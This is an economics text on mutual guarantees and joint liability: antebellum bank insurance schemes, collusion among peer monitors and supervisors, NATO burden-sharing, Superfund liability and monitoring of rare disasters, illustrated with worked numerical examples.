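But the two boards should have differed less than this suggests. The bad lending would cost Indiana's other 12 branches 4.8 in total and Ohio's other 33 branches 3.3. Either board could hire an examiner for far less and divide the fee among the branches, just as a mutual insurer pays for inspections. Each branch's smaller stake in Ohio matters mainly if directors had to decide individually how hard to press the examiner or whether to quarrel with a colleague. Weber's explanation is plausible, but it holds only if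 directors free-rode in board meetings as well as in their own towns.

Members' power over one another also matters, separately from their exposure to one another's losses. Indiana's branches could read monthly reports from each of the others and vote to close a branch. American insurers help pay for their rivals' failures but have no such power over them.

### Did mutual guarantees make banks safer?

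Neither funds nor mutual guarantees stopped depositors and noteholders from panicking. In May 1837 banks in New York, Vermont and Indiana stopped exchanging notes for gold and silver, as did nearly every other bank in the country. Weber reports in an early version of his paper that banks in these schemes, taken together, failed at a somewhat higher rate than other banks. Golembe and Warburton instead found fewer failures among members than non-members, both in total and as a share of banks.

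The two findings come from different comparisons. Weber compared members with uninsured banks that also held special charters from a state legislature. Golembe and Warburton's non-members included "free banks", which anyone could open by meeting set requirements and pledging bonds or mortgages to back the notes. In Indiana, 69 of the 70 banks that got into serious trouble were non-members. Members look much safer when compared with all other banks in a state than when compared only with other banks with special charters.

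Goodspeed (2017) reports in *Liability Insurance, Extended Liability, Branching, and Financial Stability* that the economist Charles Calomiris and Weber both found that privately run schemes in which members monitored one another were generally better than public funds at controlling moral hazard and limiting failures. Some reformers have cited Indiana, Ohio and Iowa in support of replacing government deposit insurance with guarantees among banks. James Hartley, an economist at Mount Holyoke College, argues that the history, examined more closely, does not support the success they claim.

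One reason for caution is that some branches survived only because others rescued them. Golembe and Warburton count one rescue in Indiana, one in Iowa and six in Ohio. Including the four failures, Ohio had ten cases of serious trouble among about 34 branches. The president of Ohio's board defended such help in 1855 by saying one branch's failure would probably have brought down several others. Like clearinghouses, the branches may have prevented failures both by restraining weak banks beforehand and by lending to them in a crisis. A branch that expected a rescue might also have taken more risk.

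Goodspeed tried to compare more fairly by looking at neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where soil, trade and local attitudes were likely to be similar. His data cover 972 banks between 1794 and 1863. He distinguished between whether a state had a scheme in a given year and how long the scheme had been in place, because it might take years to change how bankers behaved.

| Type of mutual guarantee | Scheme in force that year | Each extra year of the scheme |
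|---|---|---|
| All debts | Failure 7.9 points less likely in the panic of 1837 | Failure 1.2 points more likely over the whole period |
| Notes only | Failure 6.2 points less likely outside the panics | Failure 2.2 points more likely in the panic of 1857 |

The 6.2-point fall was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Goodspeed also found that banks with longer mutual coverage kept less cash in proportion to their debts. Where the guarantee covered only notes, they also borrowed more relative to their capital. The results could mean that mutual guarantees protected banks at first but made them careless as they came to rely on the protection.

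By contrast, banks with longer experience of double liability were less likely to fail in the panic of 1857, by about 1 percentage point for each extra year. Under double liability, shareholders in a failed bank could lose their investment plus an equal amount. Like the findings on British and Chinese auditors, this fits the view that liability for one's own mistakes does more good than liability for someone else's.

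However, longer coverage by a guarantee of all debts appears to have caused failures, which is puzzling because only Indiana had such a system and none of its branches failed. Goodspeed counts a bank as failed if it made loans in one year and none in the next, which could include a branch that closed peacefully when its charter ended. He also measures coverage by state, though he treats later banks in New York and Vermont separately because most did not join their states' funds. By 1855 only about one Indiana bank in eight belonged to the State Bank. If he counted the others as covered, the failures of Indiana's free banks would make the mutual guarantee look worse than it was.

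### What thirteen branches can prove

Indiana's branches might have avoided failure by luck, even if exposure made no difference. Four of Ohio's 34 branches failed, or about 12 per cent. If each of Indiana's 13 branches had faced the same risk, independently of the others, the chance that none would fail would have been about 20 per cent. The difference between the two states is therefore weak evidence for Weber's explanation.

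The 13 branches were not really independent. They all answered to one board, followed the same rules and depended on the same local economy. A few unusually capable directors could have made the whole system safer. Golembe and Warburton thought it hard to credit Indiana's success to anything but excellent supervision. Their view agrees with Weber's about the value of a strong board, but leaves open whether the board was strong because its members had so much to lose.

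A lack of competition may also have helped Indiana. Until 1851 the State Bank's branches were the only banks in the state, so they had less need to take risks to keep customers. Timing probably favoured Ohio, which began its system after the depression of the early 1840s had ended. Indiana's system had been running for only three years when the panic of 1837 began, which makes its record more impressive. Michigan set up a fund on New York's model in 1836, and all but one of its member banks closed within three years. Michigan's banks lacked Indiana's powers over one another, but they also had almost no time to build a fund, so even a well-designed scheme might have struggled there.

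Creditors did better under mutual guarantees because Ohio could call on the surviving branches as soon as another failed, while New York's fund could pay out only what it had collected or, later, borrowed. Ohio's guarantee protected noteholders whether or not the branches had monitored one another.

### Later insurance funds

Between 1907 and 1917, several states set up funds to protect bank deposits. As in New York's earlier scheme, member banks paid for failures they had little power to prevent. Goodspeed summarises research by Calomiris, Wheelock and Wilson, and Weber, which found that state deposit insurance before 1933 was generally unsuccessful. Insured banks were more likely to fail and suffered larger falls in the value of their assets. The record of these funds supports Weber's argument that making banks contribute is not enough, but it does not show that a board of bankers would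 have done better.

A later group of privately managed funds insured savings institutions, small industrial banks and some credit unions. *Lessons from the Collapse of Three State-Chartered Private Deposit Insurance Funds* (Todd, 1994) reports that funds of this kind failed in eight states between 1976 and 1991, beginning in Mississippi and ending in Rhode Island.

Ohio's fund collapsed in 1985, after a run on one savings institution in Cincinnati spread to others. State law required the insured institutions to own the fund. *The Ohio Banking Crisis*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that this ownership was why the fund had so little control over them. It argued that an independent insurer seeking a profit would have watched them carefully, while a fund could hardly be strict with its own owners. Indiana's branches had also supervised themselves, through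 a board on which they held most of the seats, but each could have lost a fifth of its capital by being lenient.

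## Collusion against the lender, insurer or regulator

The directors of Indiana's State Bank saw monthly reports from every branch, so they were well placed to stop bad lending. They could also have agreed to overlook one another's bad loans. Neighbours in a borrowing group have the same choice. If B can see that A's cow is alive, she can tell the lender or agree to say that it died.

### A promise the lender never sees

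Suppose A owes a lender 120 for a cow and has the money to repay. The lender will accept 40 if the cow has died and B confirms it. A offers B a side contract, a deal hidden from the lender, that pays B 30 to say falsely that the cow has died. If B agrees, the lender loses 80, of which A keeps 50 and B gets 30.

A might compensate B with a favour instead of cash, such as lending B an ox at ploughing time or promising to tell the same lie for B next year. A lender might notice money changing hands but is unlikely to notice an extra favour between neighbours.

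No court will enforce the deal, and once B has lied, A would rather keep the 30. B cannot complain to the lender without admitting that she lied. But if A expects B's help over the next few years to be worth 50, and would lose it by cheating her, A will pay her. The lender was counting on this same social collateral to make A repay the loan.

The lender could instead pay B to tell the truth. Since A gains 80 from the lie, the reward must exceed 80 to beat any bribe A might offer. But if the reward is 90, A and B can agree that A will claim the cow died, B will expose her, and they will split the 90. A fine of 90 for lying would prevent this, provided A could pay another 90.

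### When the supervisor takes the worker's side

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed collusion in a setting with a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who sees things the principal cannot. In his example, a production engineer checks a sample of a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. The principal sees only that the pieces have arrived. If the worker cannot secretly pay the engineer, the principal can pay the engineer a fixed salary, which gives him no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the engineer reports more faults.

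Hidden payments undermine this arrangement. If the worker loses 10 for each reported fault and the engineer has found six, the worker will pay up to 60 for a clean report. The engineer's salary is the same either way, so he gains from any bribe. In Tirole's example, the reports become worthless and the principal does better without a supervisor. The result is less extreme if the principal later learns something about the quality of the pieces and can tie the engineer's pay to it.

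Tirole thought most hidden payments would be non-monetary. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly as evidence that supervisors protect the people they supervise. Managers there found it very hard to get information from foremen, who usually sided with the employees.

A supervisor can also take a bribe not to monitor at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from misreporting what he has seen. They find that the principal can ignore the danger of bribes not to monitor if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

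Tirole identified one case in which hidden payments don't harm the principal. If the supervisor doesn't mind risk, he can bear the whole gain or loss from the work and leave the principal with a fixed income. He then has no reason to accept a bribe of 20 for passing faulty pieces that would cost him 50.

### Who bears the rest of the loss

Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating trade among agents*, studied when a principal should contract with a group and when with each member separately. The answer depends largely on how much of the harm they cause the members bear themselves. If they bear all of it, whether or not anyone finds out, they gain nothing by hiding it, and cooperation helps them overcome free-riding and take as much care as the harm justifies. But members who cooperate when outsiders bear part of the harm will do what is best for themselves at the outsiders' expense.

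If four firms each own 10 and are jointly liable for a disaster that would cost 100, together they can pay at most 40. If care costs 3 in total and cuts the chance of a disaster from 15 to 5 per cent, it reduces the average damage by 10 but saves the firms only 4. No firm would pay for care alone, since it would spend 3 to save 1, but all four gain if they share the cost. In this case their cooperation also protects outsiders, though antitrust law may restrict such cooperation among competitors.

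If care cost 6, its total benefit to everyone would still exceed its cost, but the firms would agree not to take it. Even when they cooperate perfectly, they guard against a loss of 40 rather than 100.

The firms may also be able to hide their responsibility after a disaster. Suppose hiding it costs them 5 and works three times in four, and care again costs 3. The table shows what each plan costs the firms and the outsiders on average.

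| Plan | Firms' average cost | Outsiders' average unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither care nor concealment | 6.00 | 9.00 |
| Care only | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Concealment only | 2.25 | 13.50 |
| Both | 3.75 | 4.50 |

Taking no care and hiding any disaster is the cheapest plan for the firms and the worst for outsiders. A disaster they plan to hide costs the firms only 15 on average, so taking care, which lowers its probability by ten percentage points, would save them 1.5, half of what care costs. All the firms must cooperate in the plan, because any one of them could reveal the truth.

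Richer firms would have even more reason to hide a disaster. If the four firms could pay the full 100, hiding it would cut its average cost to them from 100 to 30.

### Group loans that allow for collusion

Borrowers can also collude before they take a loan, by misrepresenting how risky they are. *Group Lending with Adverse Selection* (Laffont and N'Guessan, 1999) studies a bank that cannot tell safe borrowers from risky ones, although the borrowers know each other. Suppose a successful project brings in 200 and a failed one nothing. Safe projects always succeed, risky ones succeed eight times in ten, and any borrower could earn 40 doing something else.

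The bank offers pairs of borrowers a choice of two contracts. Under either contract, each borrower pays 160 if both projects succeed. If only one succeeds, the successful borrower pays 200 under the contract meant for safe pairs and 110 under the one meant for risky pairs. Safe pairs will accept the first contract because their projects never fail. Each borrower, safe or risky, ends up with 40 on average, just enough to make the loan worth taking, and the bank keeps the rest.

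A safe borrower can do better by pairing with a risky one and claiming that both are risky. She then gets 50 on average, because she pays only 110 when her partner fails. Her partner gets 32, because the safe borrower never fails, so the partner never pays the lower amount. The partner would refuse unless the safe borrower offered her a side payment. A side payment of 9 would leave both with 41.

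Under a collusion-proof contract, members cannot gain from a side contract. In this model, the bank's best collusion-proof contract offers every pair the terms it had meant for risky pairs. A mixed pair still receives 82 in total, but no longer has to lie to get it.

The bank still earns more than it would from individual loans. To attract risky borrowers as well as safe ones, it could charge at most 150 for an individual loan. That would bring in 270 on average from one borrower of each kind, compared with 278 from a mixed pair. The bank would earn more than 278 if it could prevent side payments, and less if borrowers chose their own partners, because safe borrowers would then look for risky ones. In Ghatak's model, safe borrowers pair with each other. The models differ because Laffont and N'Guessan's bank charges a borrower less when her partner fails, the reverse of ordinary joint liability.

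### Getting members to report one another

Under cross-reporting, the lender asks each member about the others. Rai and Sjostrom (2004), in *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?*, studied borrowers who could help each other in hard times but could not write complete insurance contracts. Suppose A earned nothing, B earned 300, and each owes 100. If A can report that B had the money and refused to help, B has more reason to pay A's debt. Rai and Sjostrom found that a lender needs such reports to get the best result, and that the reports give unsuccessful borrowers more bargaining power.

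According to *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?* (2002), a summary of an earlier version, borrowers' reports to the bank remain valuable even if borrowers can agree on what to say. Combined with joint liability, these reports produce an efficient result as long as borrowers cannot enforce promises that depend on how each project turns out. The summary adds that any case for joint liability must rest on limits to side contracts, because borrowers who could enforce every promise could insure one another under individual loans too.

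But Rai and Sjostrom were concerned with help for unlucky members, and cross-reporting may do little to prevent a lie that benefits both members. In the cow example, the lender asked B about A, but B's answer was useless because she trusted A to pay her.

A regulator might reward the first member to confess. Suppose the four firms have hidden a disaster, and the regulator will excuse the first to report it from paying its 10. A firm that stays silent has a one-in-four chance of having to pay, so confessing saves it 2.5 on average. If the others would retaliate by withdrawing business worth 6, the firm will stay silent unless the regulator adds a reward of more than 3.5. With a reward of 4, the firms together lose only 26 when a disaster happens, since three pay 10 and the fourth receives 4. Care would then save them 2.6, less than its cost of 3, so they would report disasters without trying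 to prevent them.

Random outside audits make concealment less likely to succeed. In the example, the chance of discovery would have to rise from 25 to 62.5 per cent before firms that planned to hide a disaster would find care worth paying for. Regulators can often make up for infrequent audits with larger fines, but these firms have only 40 to lose. The auditors may also become friendly with the firms. Tirole thought this risk helped explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post. Newcomers have no ties to the firms, but they may not know where to look.

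Lenders can also stagger loans so that some members are waiting while others repay. Conning, in *Joint-liability Loans Under Moral Hazard*, stresses that effective peer monitoring depends on the timing of loans. Suppose a loan requires a repayment of 120, and two borrowers each value access to future loans at 100. If both have loans, they gain 20 each by defaulting together. If only A has one, defaulting saves her 120 but costs the pair access to future loans worth 200 in total, so she cannot compensate B and still gain. B therefore has good reason to make A repay.

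Staggering stops working if the repayment exceeds 200, or if the borrowers expect the lender to collapse, which would make their places in the queue worthless. Staggering also makes B wait for money she may need now.

### When a whole group stops paying

A successful side contract is hard to detect, so researchers have better evidence on collective default, in which members who could pay stop paying together. *Strategic Default in joint liability groups* (Giné, Krishnaswamy and Ponce, 2011) studies the Indian repayment ban discussed earlier, which a Muslim committee in the town of Kolar announced on 28 January 2009. The ban did not apply to Hindus, but the Hindu members of a group would also lose access to future loans if its Muslim members stopped paying.

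Giné and colleagues examined more than 54,000 loans that seven lenders had made before the ban. Hindus also defaulted more often after it. Among Hindus with several loans in mixed groups, each additional percentage point of Muslim members raised the chance of default after the ban by about 0.4 percentage points. At that rate, a woman who belonged to one group that was 10 per cent Muslim and another that was 60 per cent Muslim would have been about 20 percentage points more likely to default on her loan from the second.

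If the borrower had run out of money, or had stopped feeling ashamed of default, she would probably have defaulted on both loans. Among survey respondents who had missed payments, 89 per cent of Hindus and 95 per cent of Muslims said they had had the money but chose not to pay.

These borrowers did not need a secret agreement. The lenders treated members who were willing to pay as defaulters along with the rest of their group, so a Hindu borrower could see for herself that repaying would not save her access to credit. The study is a preliminary draft, but it gives good support to Besley and Coate's account of how one default causes another. It is not evidence that members had made side contracts.

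Kono (2013), in *Microcredit Games with Noisy Signals*, tried to distinguish collusion from free-riding in repayment games in four Vietnamese villages. A free-rider is more likely to default when her partner seems to have done well, because the partner can cover for her. In what Kono calls collusion, both default when one has done badly, because the other doesn't want to pay for two. When players had poor or no information about their partners' incomes, joint liability increased default among those who could have repaid. These preliminary results gave clearer evidence of free-riding than of collusion.

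A lender can make collective default less likely by asking members to cover only part of one another's debts. In the model from *Optimal (Partial) Group Liability in Microfinance Lending* (2012), members help one another more as liability increases, until it becomes so large that they prefer to default. In the earlier example based on Besley and Coate's model, a borrower with 300 accepted a penalty of half her income, or 150, rather than pay 200. If the lender had asked for only 40 towards her partner's loan, she would have paid the total of 140. But in a year when she earned only 260, she would have defaulted because the penalty would have been only 130.

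## Unequal members and who ends up paying

In the earlier group of eleven, each of A's ten peers would save only 0.3 from a visit that cost 0.8, so nobody visited A. Now suppose B bears half of any loss and the other nine peers share the rest equally. B visits A because a visit would save B 1.5, while the other nine don't because each would save only about 0.17.

B has a net gain of 0.7, while the nine small peers together gain 1.5 without making the visit. Olson called this pattern the exploitation of the great by the small, although B still does better by going than by staying at home. Inequality also determines who visits. In the group of four, A often went unwatched because each peer hoped another would go. B can't hope for that, since the small peers will never go.

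But B makes too few visits. Suppose a second visit, also costing 0.8, would save the peers a further 1.2. B's half of that is 0.6, less than the visit costs, so B does not go again. If the peers split the cost of each visit in proportion to what it saved them, B would pay 0.4 and each small peer about 0.04, and all ten would want both visits.

### Who paid for NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this argument to countries that defend one another. An army that deters an attack on one ally often protects the others at little extra cost. In their example, Big Atlantis would buy 10 units of defence if it were alone, and Little Atlantis would buy 4. As allies, both enjoy Big's 10 units, which is more than Little wanted to pay for, so Little buys none and Big pays for everything. The split is less extreme if Little puts some of the money it saves back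 into defence.

Olson and Zeckhauser's theory implies that the larger members of NATO would spend a greater share of their income on defence. In 1964 the United States spent 9 per cent of its national income on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7 per cent. On Olson and Zeckhauser's figures, the United States had about 60 per cent of the 14 members' combined income and accounted for about 71 per cent of their defence spending. The correlation between a country's rank by income and its rank by share of income spent on defence was 0.49, significant at the 5 per cent level.

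Portugal and the United States have a large influence on this result. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest burden, partly because of its war against an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO. The correlation rises to about 0.73 without Portugal. It falls to about 0.36 without the United States, which is too low to be significant among 13 countries.

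It is also unclear how much of a country's spending to count. European governments have answered American complaints by pointing out that much American defence spending serves purposes outside Europe, and that some of them do more than their share of United Nations peacekeeping. Economists who repeated the test on later years generally found a weaker link between size and burden after the late 1960s, when NATO began to rely more on conventional forces, which mainly benefit the country that has them. Olson and Zeckhauser had expected such private benefits to make burdens less unequal. They also thought that allies who distrusted one another might contribute more, because each would want its own army.

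Olson and Zeckhauser thought the small allies usually had a better bargaining position than the largest one. If the United States withheld its forces to make the others pay, it would lose protection that it valued more than any other ally did. Even if it succeeded, Luxembourg could add very little.

### Who can monitor the largest member?

B's large stake gives B a reason to watch A, but somebody also has to watch B. Suppose B's failure would cause a loss of 1,000. B can pay 400, and the ten other members own 10 each, so outsiders would lose the remaining 500. If B is careless, the chance of this loss rises by ten percentage points, and an inspection corrects the carelessness half the time.

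An inspection saves each small member 0.5 on average, or 5 for all ten. If inspecting a business as large as B's costs 8, the ten would not pay for it even if they could agree to share the bill. The inspection would save outsiders 25, so a regulator acting for them would have good reason to send an inspector.

The small members also cannot put much pressure on B. If B took care, it would save 40 on average and the ten others would save 10 in total. If care costs 60, B will not take it, and the others cannot afford to cover the remaining 20, although care would save everyone together 100. The small members may also depend on B for business, much as other banks depended on the Metropolitan in 1884. B can watch the small members and pay for their failures, but they cannot do either for B unless the rules make B pay for its own inspection.

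### One bill for a shared waste site

Superfund, the programme the US Congress created in 1980 to clean up contaminated sites, divides the bills among very unequal companies. Liability is strict, and PolicyRisk's summary of the statute lists four kinds of party who can be liable: a site's current owners and operators, those who owned or ran it at the time of disposal, companies that arranged to send waste there, and transporters who chose the site.

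The 1980 act did not mention joint and several liability. Kornhauser and Revesz (1995), in *Evaluating the Effects of Alternative Superfund Liability Rules*, explain that courts imposed it where the harm was indivisible and that Congress implicitly accepted this when it amended the act in 1986. Once waste from many companies' leaking drums has mixed in the ground, it is hard for any one company to show which part of the damage it caused.

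Suppose a site costs $10 million to clean up. A, B and C sent 90 per cent of the waste, and a hundred small firms each sent an equal share of the rest. The government collects the whole sum from B. The table shows what each company would pay after contribution if the solvent companies divided a bankrupt company's share in proportion to their own waste.

| Company | Share of waste | Pays if all are solvent | Pays if A is bankrupt |
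|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $4 million | $0 |
| B | 30% | $3 million | $5 million |
| C | 20% | $2 million | $3.3 million |
| Each small firm | 0.1% | $10,000 | $16,700 |

In practice the small firms may pay less than this. If suing a firm for $16,700 would cost B $20,000 in legal fees, B will not sue, and the large companies will bear that firm's share, as in Olson's account. But a small firm cannot be sure that nobody will sue it, and defending itself might cost more than its share. The act therefore lets the government settle early with minor contributors and protects those who settle from contribution claims. If each of the hundred small firms paid $15,000, a little less than its share of the enlarged bill, B and C would have to pay the remaining $8.5 million.

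If no responsible party can pay, a trust fund can finance the cleanup. PolicyRisk reports that excise taxes on the chemical industry, which Congress reinstated in 2022, support the fund. Chemical companies can therefore help pay to clean up a site where they never sent waste.

Large contributors often form a group to hire engineers, deal with the government and agree on a formula for dividing the cost. In *United States v. Hardage* (1990), a case in the federal district court for western Oklahoma, the government had sued 36 companies over a site in 1986. Most had allegedly sent between 100,000 and 1.7 million gallons of hazardous substances each. In November 1988, 24 of the companies accepted liability and acknowledged shared responsibility for carrying out a cleanup. If they had split the cost by volume, a company at the top of that range would have owed 17 times as much as one at the bottom.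 This formula is simple, but a company that sent a large amount of mildly harmful waste may object to it.

### Old waste and new waste

Much of this money paid for waste that companies had dumped before 1980. A company in 1965 had no reason to expect a bill in 1990, so the bill could not have led it to inspect the landfill. The companies at such a site now have a reason to find other contributors, because each solvent one reduces what the rest must pay, but finding them does not prevent any pollution.

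Liability for future waste can change what a company does. In *Managing Hazardous Waste* (2007), a draft fact sheet, the National Park Service warns that companies remain liable for damage from the waste they generate even after disposal, and so should choose a disposal site carefully. Ignorance does not protect a company either. A file of the Alaska Legislature reproduces an appeal court's ruling against the owners of the Bluff Road site, who said they had never inspected it before 1977. The judges replied that the statute did not sanction "such willful or negligent blindness on the part of absentee owners."

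The trade article *Audits of hazardous waste TSDFs let generators sleep easy* reports that stricter enforcement of Superfund and of the main federal law on handling hazardous waste forced companies to investigate the treatment, storage and disposal facilities they used. They had to examine each facility's finances as well as its environmental practices. Finances matter because, according to the insurer AXA XL, companies that sent waste to a disposal site may have to pay for immediate hazards and continuing cleanup if the site fails financially. The audit article adds that consultants were more likely to perform the thorough audits, such as those for groups of companies.

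A company may find an audit worthwhile only if others share its cost. Suppose a site has 40 equal customers, and poor storage adds one percentage point to the chance of a $20 million cleanup that the operator cannot pay for. Each customer would owe $500,000 for the cleanup. If an audit has a 50% chance of revealing the problem early enough for a company to send its waste elsewhere, it saves that company $2,500 on average. No single company would pay $10,000 for the audit, but five could pay $2,000 each. If half the customers were bankrupt, the others would owe $1 million each, and the audit would be worth twice as much to them.

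CHWMEG, an association of waste producers, has organised audits of this kind since 1995. It has more than 315 member organisations and has produced more than 6,300 reviews of over 2,200 facilities in 56 countries, according to ISWA, an international waste association that CHWMEG has joined. CHWMEG does not admit commercial waste facilities as members. European Business Magazine calls its way of paying for the reviews a "shared-cost" model.

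*Environmental, Health, Safety and Liability Review of Global Waste and Material Management* (SC&A, 2014) describes how SC&A, a contractor, reviews sites for CHWMEG. SC&A carried out 175 of these reviews between 2003 and 2014. Its reviewers complete a questionnaire, interview regulators, tour the site, read its records and question its staff. They then write a report that includes a risk assessment.

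CHWMEG can limit free-riding because only companies that pay for a report receive it. Companies that do not pay still benefit if the operator fixes a problem found in the report to keep its customers. But if the companies that read the report leave, the site may keep leaking, and less careful companies may take their place. Leaving does not end a company's liability for waste it has already sent, so an audit is most valuable before the first shipment.

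These companies monitor a shared supplier rather than one another, although joint and several liability makes them responsible for one another's waste. The number of reviews shows that waste producers will pay for monitoring, but it doesn't measure how much pollution the monitoring prevented. Superfund may not be the only reason they monitor, since ISWA says the European Union and California increasingly require companies to audit their waste suppliers.

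Some companies may avoid proper disposal, and those that dump their waste secretly have no reason to audit a legal site. The EPA's inspector general (1997) audited the documents that track hazardous waste from its producer to a permitted facility and found that the high cost of proper disposal gave companies a strong incentive to bypass it. Federal and state authorities had limited resources to check, so nobody knew how well the tracking system worked.

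### How one insolvent company affects another

Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, analyse how liability affects two companies that dump waste in the same landfill. Each extra load adds more to the cleanup cost than the one before. If both companies can pay in full and they split the cost in proportion to how much each has dumped, strict liability leads them to dump too much, with or without joint and several liability.

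Suppose cleaning up 20,000 drums costs $4 million and cleaning up 30,000 costs $9 million. If two companies, Row and Column, have each dumped 10,000, each owes $2 million. If Column dumps another 10,000, Column owes $6 million and Row owes $3 million. Column's extra drums add $5 million to the total cost, of which Column pays $4 million and Row pays $1 million. Row therefore has some reason to monitor Column even when both are solvent.

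Kornhauser and Revesz mention a rule, proposed by Miceli and Segerson, that would charge each company for all the damage it adds. If 10,000 drums cost $1 million to clean up and 20,000 cost $4 million, two companies that dumped 10,000 each would pay $3 million apiece, or $6 million in total for a $4 million cleanup. As with Holmstrom's teams, giving every member the right incentive requires the members together to lose more than the outsider lost.

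Insolvency makes the choice of liability rule matter. Suppose Row has no assets, so it dumps 30,000 drums, the most it can use. Column can dump 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 drums. The second 10,000 would earn Column $7 million, and the third 10,000 would earn it $5 million.

| Column dumps | Total cleanup cost | Column owes under joint and several liability | Column owes under several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
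| 10,000 drums | $16 million | $16 million | $4 million |
| 20,000 drums | $25 million | $25 million | $10 million |
| 30,000 drums | $36 million | $36 million | $18 million |

If Column can pay any of these sums, it dumps 10,000 drums under joint and several liability. Compared with dumping 30,000, it earns $12 million less but owes $20 million less. Under several liability it dumps 20,000, because cutting back to 10,000 would save it $6 million but cost it $7 million. Joint and several liability works better here because Column has to consider the whole cost of its waste.

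Now suppose Column has only $20 million. Under joint and several liability, it would lose all $20 million if it dumped 30,000 drums and $16 million if it dumped 10,000. Dumping the smaller amount would save Column $4 million but make it give up $12 million, so it dumps 30,000. Under several liability, it can pay its share in full and still prefers to dump 20,000. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, because Row's insolvency leads Column to behave as if it were insolvent too.

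| Column's assets | Drums under joint and several liability | Drums under several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $15 million | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| $15 million to $28 million | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| More than $28 million | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Which rule is better depends on how much the solvent company owns. The model assumes that companies cannot move their assets out of reach, for instance by leaving a risky business in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Kornhauser and Revesz add that the domino effect disappears in a model by Watts in which one company's chance of insolvency does not depend on the other's.

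Companies in this model choose only how much waste to dump. Tietenberg (1989), in *Indivisible toxic torts*, also studied companies that jointly dispose of pollution and considered other ways of dividing the damages among them. Neither analysis lets a company choose its partners or leave for another landfill, although audits help companies make these choices.

The example nevertheless suggests that joint and several liability gives a rich company much more reason to monitor a poor one, provided it has some way to restrain it. If Column has ample assets and dumps 10,000 drums, persuading Row to cut its dumping from 30,000 drums to 10,000 would save Column $12 million under joint and several liability, reducing its bill from $16 million to $4 million. Under several liability, where Column dumps 20,000 drums, the same cut by Row would save Column only $4 million.

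### Settlements and small contributors

A solvent company sometimes bears only part of an insolvent company's share. Suppose the government claims 100 from Row and Column, who are equally at fault, and has an even chance of winning against each, independently of the other. If both can pay, the government will recover the full 100 three times in four, and each company expects to pay 37.5. If Row has only 40, Row expects to pay 20 and Column 40, so the government expects to recover 60. Row's expected payment falls by 17.5, but Column's rises by only 2.5. The government bears the other 15, because it can recover only 40 if it wins against Row alone.

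Small contributors can do badly in such a case. If Row was 25 per cent at fault and Column 75 per cent, Row must pay the full 100 when the government wins only against Row, even if both are solvent. On average, Row pays 31.25 and Column pays 43.75, so Row pays 71 per cent as much as Column despite causing a third as much harm. Settling may not help Row either. If a trial would cost each company 10, the government could get each to settle for 40, regardless of its share of the fault. The small company here subsidises the large one, whereas Olson expected small members to benefit at the expense of large ones.

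Joint and several liability can also discourage companies from settling. Suppose there are no legal costs and the government offers each company a settlement of 37.5. If Row accepts, the remaining claim against Column is 62.5, and Column has an even chance of defeating it. Column would rather go to court and pay 31.25 on average. The government would then recover less than if it had sued both, so it does not make the offer.

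The result reverses if the government will either win both cases or lose both. The government then expects only 50 from a trial, but Row will settle for 25 and Column for 37.5, because each would face the rest of the claim alone if it refused. Superfund cases are often somewhat like this, since a ruling that the government spent too much on a cleanup would help every defendant.

Chang and Sigman (2000), in *Incentives to Settle Under Joint and Several Liability*, extended this model to any number of defendants and tested it with data on Superfund lawsuits. They found that joint and several liability did not discourage settlements and may have encouraged them. The data also supported the model's predictions about the effect of correlation between trial outcomes.

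In a later paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Cost Recovery in Superfund Cases*, Chang and Sigman found that the government recovered substantially more under joint and several liability than it would have under several liability. In theory, the government recovers more when there are more defendants. If it has an independent 50 per cent chance of beating each defendant, it has a 75 per cent chance of beating at least one of two and an 87.5 per cent chance of beating at least one of three.

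Joint liability could discourage people from buying contaminated land, because the buyer becomes another defendant. If the government has a 50 per cent chance of recovering 100 from the present owner, a sale to a solvent buyer might raise its chance of recovering that sum from either of them to 75 per cent. Buyer and seller together would expect to pay 25 more than if the owner had kept the land, even though the sale adds no pollution.

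## Monitoring when disasters are rare

A company can look for leaking drums at a landfill before sending any waste there. A reactor owner has less evidence for judging another owner's plant, because a careless operator may run a plant for decades without an accident. Peers can therefore infer little about an operator's care from a good record, and if they wait for a bad one, they will learn of the carelessness too late.

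### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a careful firm causes a disaster in 0.1 per cent of years and a careless one in 1 per cent. The chance of getting through a year without a disaster is 0.999 for the careful firm and 0.99 for the careless one. After *T* years without a disaster, the evidence favours care by

*(0.999 / 0.99)ᵀ* to 1.

This ratio grows by about 0.9 per cent a year. It reaches 20 to 1 when *T* = ln 20 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) = 2.996 / 0.00905, or about 331 years. After ten years it is only 1.09 to 1, so an observer who started with even odds would put the chance that the firm is careful at 52 per cent.

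Pooling firms' records is of limited help in monitoring any one firm. Ninety-five reactors accumulate 331 reactor-years in about three and a half years, but their combined record is informative only about the group, and one careless plant among 94 careful ones would hardly affect it.

A disaster is stronger evidence of carelessness, because it is ten times as likely at a careless firm. But if nine firms in ten are careful, about 47 per cent of disasters will happen at careful firms. Peers who expelled every firm that had a disaster would be wrong almost half the time.

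### Near misses

A backup generator that fails to start does no harm while the main power supply is working, but it may be a sign of poor maintenance. Suppose careful firms have 0.1 such warning events a year and careless firms have 1. If the events occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of having none in *T* years is *e*^(−0.1*T*) for a careful firm and *e*^(−*T*) for a careless one. A record with no warning events is therefore *e*^(0.9*T*) times as likely for a careful firm as for a careless one, and this ratio reaches 20 to 1 after about 3.3 years.

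This works only if firms report honestly. The table is based on the assumptions that careful firms report every event and that observers know what share of their events careless firms report.

| What observers count | Careful firm, per year | Careless firm, per year | Event-free years needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters | 0.001 | 0.01 | 331 |
| Warning events, if careless firms report all | 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 |
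| If careless firms report half | 0.1 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
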